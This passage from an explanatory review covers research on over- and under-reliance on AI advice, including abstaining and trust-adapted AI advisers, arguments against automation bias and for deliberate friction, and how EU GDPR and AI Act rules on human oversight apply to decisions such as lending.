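The two effects differed significantly from each other, but the fall among everyone else was not statistically significant on its own. Whether people thought of themselves as experts predicted how they responded to abstention, while their actual accuracy did not.

Among self-rated experts who had first chosen a poor option, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised, but stayed roughly stable when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of comparing every recommendation with their own view. These people reported less mental effort when the AI abstained, but in the statistical model this accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

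Abstention therefore reduced under-reliance among self-rated experts. The AI's advice was never wrong, so the experiment could not test whether abstention also increased over-reliance. A real system that abstained when its confidence was low would give bad advice less often, which could outweigh any such increase, but the experiment deliberately left this benefit out.

### Explanations that depend on trust

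The designs described so far treat everyone alike, although some people trust an AI too much and others too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the help according to each person's current trust. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed imaginary patients, each working through 30 problems. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's advice, answered again and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

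Doctors' trust predicted how they handled the next disagreement. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of right diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The AI therefore gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test with the language model Llama 3.1, 30 people received this help and 30 did not:

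| When the person and the AI disagreed | No added reasons | Trust-adapted reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers right, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates also fell, from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the improvement in one outweighed any worsening in the other. Earlier experiments with a simulated AI had the same pattern. Showing supporting reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions worse, perhaps because they saw more misleading explanations.

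The evidence is still thin. Each condition had only 20 or 30 people. The researchers compared the groups at moments of low or high trust, but the added reasons could change people's later trust, so the groups may have differed in who reached those moments and on which problems. In the experiments with supporting reasons, people also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, which may have contributed to the results.

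A separate test examined the effect of waiting by itself. When trust was high, making people pause for 10 seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, showing people a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not lead them to accept more correct advice. The message was untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning.

Few workplaces could copy the method directly. A lender can't tell its officers after each loan whether they were right, and officers may not want to keep rating their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions instead, but their methods were poor at detecting low or high trust. They also warn that a company could use knowledge of people's trust to manipulate them.

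### Whether people owe others their own judgement

These experiments evaluate a design by the errors it prevents and causes. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that uncritical deference is also wrong in itself. In what they call weak automation bias, a person follows an AI without looking at available evidence against it, which may be negligent. In strong automation bias, the person has seen that evidence and follows the AI anyway.

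One example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. The AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI learned from data containing few people with such incomes, but defers to it because it is usually right.

Jovchevski and colleagues' first objection concerns the officer's autonomy, or ability to act on their own beliefs and values. An officer who is sure that the AI is wrong but obeys it acts against their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this argument doesn't cover an unsure officer who sensibly trusts the AI more than their own judgement. They add that even this officer should trust the AI less after it makes repeated errors, and that someone who never does so may have stopped using their ability to revise their beliefs.

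Organisations may be partly to blame when people defer to AI. If a bank treats the AI's answer as the default and makes officers justify every deviation, officers may stop seeing themselves as entitled to judge. On this view, deference can damage autonomy even when each decision to defer seems reasonable.

The second objection, from Jovchevski and colleagues, is that anyone making a decision that could gravely harm someone has a duty to justify it with reasons about that case, such as "the applicant cannot afford the repayments". "The AI is usually right" doesn't qualify, because it is a reason about the AI. They argue that a human is kept involved so that someone treats the recommendation as open to challenge, which an official who merely approves it doesn't do.

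Jovchevski and colleagues propose two forms of deliberate friction to encourage such challenges. A Reflection Machine asks questions, such as what else could explain two months without income. A defeater gives a specific reason for doubt, either that the AI's data are unreliable or that other evidence points to a different answer. For example, it could show that the shop owner had recently claimed for water damage. The researchers acknowledge that people may come to treat the questions as a formality, that too many defeaters could overwhelm them, and that neither tool suits decisions made in seconds.

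One objection to friction is that it can reduce accuracy, which harms patients or borrowers and not the professional whose autonomy it protects. Kokje and colleagues similarly note that in face matching, under-reliance is the greater concern if the AI is much more accurate than people.

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and is wrong about 50. Doctors who accept everything make 50 errors. With friction, they catch 15 of the AI's errors but reject 38 of its 950 right readings, so they make 73. Friction breaks even here only if

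share of wrong readings caught = 19 × share of right readings rejected

because there are 19 right readings for every wrong one. In this example the doctors catch 30% and reject 4%, a ratio of only 7.5. They can tell right readings from wrong ones better than chance, yet 23 more patients get a wrong result.

Defenders of friction would have to show either that it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones well enough to meet this standard, or that respect for the patient justifies the additional errors. The second claim would be more convincing if patients who knew the error rates preferred a doctor who used independent judgement. Defenders would also need evidence that friction makes people think rather than just tick another box.

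Critics of friction need evidence that the AI is more accurate in the cases where people would override it, including those where people have information the AI lacks, and not just on average. The results for most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues would support the critics, but one in ten judges overrode the algorithm well. Critics would also have to show that the AI's advantage will last as conditions change, and that the people affected are owed nothing beyond an accurate decision.

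Jovchevski and colleagues concede that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people can't check, but they see a problem when the person has evidence that the AI is wrong. They cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue and then saw an AI's estimates. The experts adopted AI estimates that contradicted their own 67 times, which improved the result in 29 cases and worsened it in 38, so they would have done slightly better to make none of those changes. A single wrong decision to defer would be much weaker evidence against deferring, since even a sensible policy of deferring to a better judge sometimes fails.

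### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

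A lender can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware that they may over-rely on it, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

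Article 86 lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused borrower could therefore learn how the lender used a credit score. But this explanation comes after the decision, so it can't help the loan officer catch a mistake beforehand.

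Under the Act as adopted, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Whether Article 14 already binds a lender's system therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal, which can be checked in the Act's current text.

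### Whether people can do what the rules expect

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, including the GDPR and the first draft of the AI Act. These policies rely on people to correct algorithms' mistakes, but he concludes that most research finds people can't do this reliably.

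He argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than a gap in the rules. It makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. In experiments by Vicente and Matute, people estimated an AI's error rate almost correctly and still copied its mistakes. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

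The maze experiments and the best bail judges are evidence that people can sometimes oversee an AI well. But these successes depended on the task and the person, so a general rule requiring human involvement doesn't guarantee good oversight.

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after a democratic process had approved it.

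A lender could likewise measure its officers' RAIR and RSR on past loans with known outcomes. Officers who rejected most of both the right and the wrong recommendations would satisfy a rule that requires only that people be able to override the AI, but they would not be overseeing it well.
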